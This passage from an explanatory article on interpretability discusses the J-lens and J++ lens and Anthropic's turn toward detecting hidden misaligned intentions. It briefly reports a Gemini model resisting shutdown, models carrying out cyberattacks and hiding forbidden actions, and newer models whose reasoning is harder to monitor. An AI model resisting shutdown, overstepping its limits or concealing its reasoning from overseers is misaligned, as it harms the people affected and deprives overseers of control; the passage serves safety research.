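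Most of the model's processing is automatic and happens outside the J-space. The Spanish example shows that the model can keep using information after researchers disrupt the part the lens reads. An empty readout is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent.

Averaging over prompts can also hide effects that cancel out. Suppose a direction for "this statement is correct" raises the logit of "Yes" by 1 when the question is "Is this true?" and lowers it by 1 when the question is "Is this false?" If both questions are equally common, the average effect is zero and neither effect shows up in the lens. An attribution graph avoids this because it uses the attention patterns and active features of a specific prompt.

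Some positions also give very noisy Jacobians, which distort the average. In October 2026, Anthropic published an improved version, the J++ lens. It sorts the activity at each layer into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each, and combines them with learned weights that mostly discard the clusters with poor readouts. It also uses a different method for the backward passes and filters out words that appear for no good reason. The J++ lens still has one matrix per layer, and it finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

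The J-lens can also be used with the units discussed earlier. Shone and Dunlap used it to work out what each neuron writes to the residual stream, and found that one neuron's contribution was "John" in two unrelated contexts.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey, who had led the Haiku study, announced that full decomposition was no longer the main focus of Anthropic's interpretability team. The team now concentrates on detecting misaligned intentions that a model doesn't express and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and how training generalises.

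Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The simple approach that explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown may not work for much longer. This makes tools that examine a model's internal activity more valuable. For monitoring, though, a probe or a lens may be enough, and both are much easier to run on every conversation than an attribution graph.

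Another reason is that models have caused incidents, including cyberattacks on real people and systems, and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and what in its situation led to its decision. Lindsey also wants to understand how training will affect a model's behaviour in new situations, because alignment training often generalises poorly.

These reasons mostly concern urgency, and none of them shows that decomposition has failed. A method that gives satisfying insight on a quarter of short prompts is hard to rely on when an investigation has to explain one particular conversation. But the work still includes tracing causes, which is what probes and lenses do worst.

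Feature research continued while the priorities were changing. In May 2026, Anthropic published the experiments on why only some of several similar features change a model's answer, and in June it published its work on turn-averaged SAEs.
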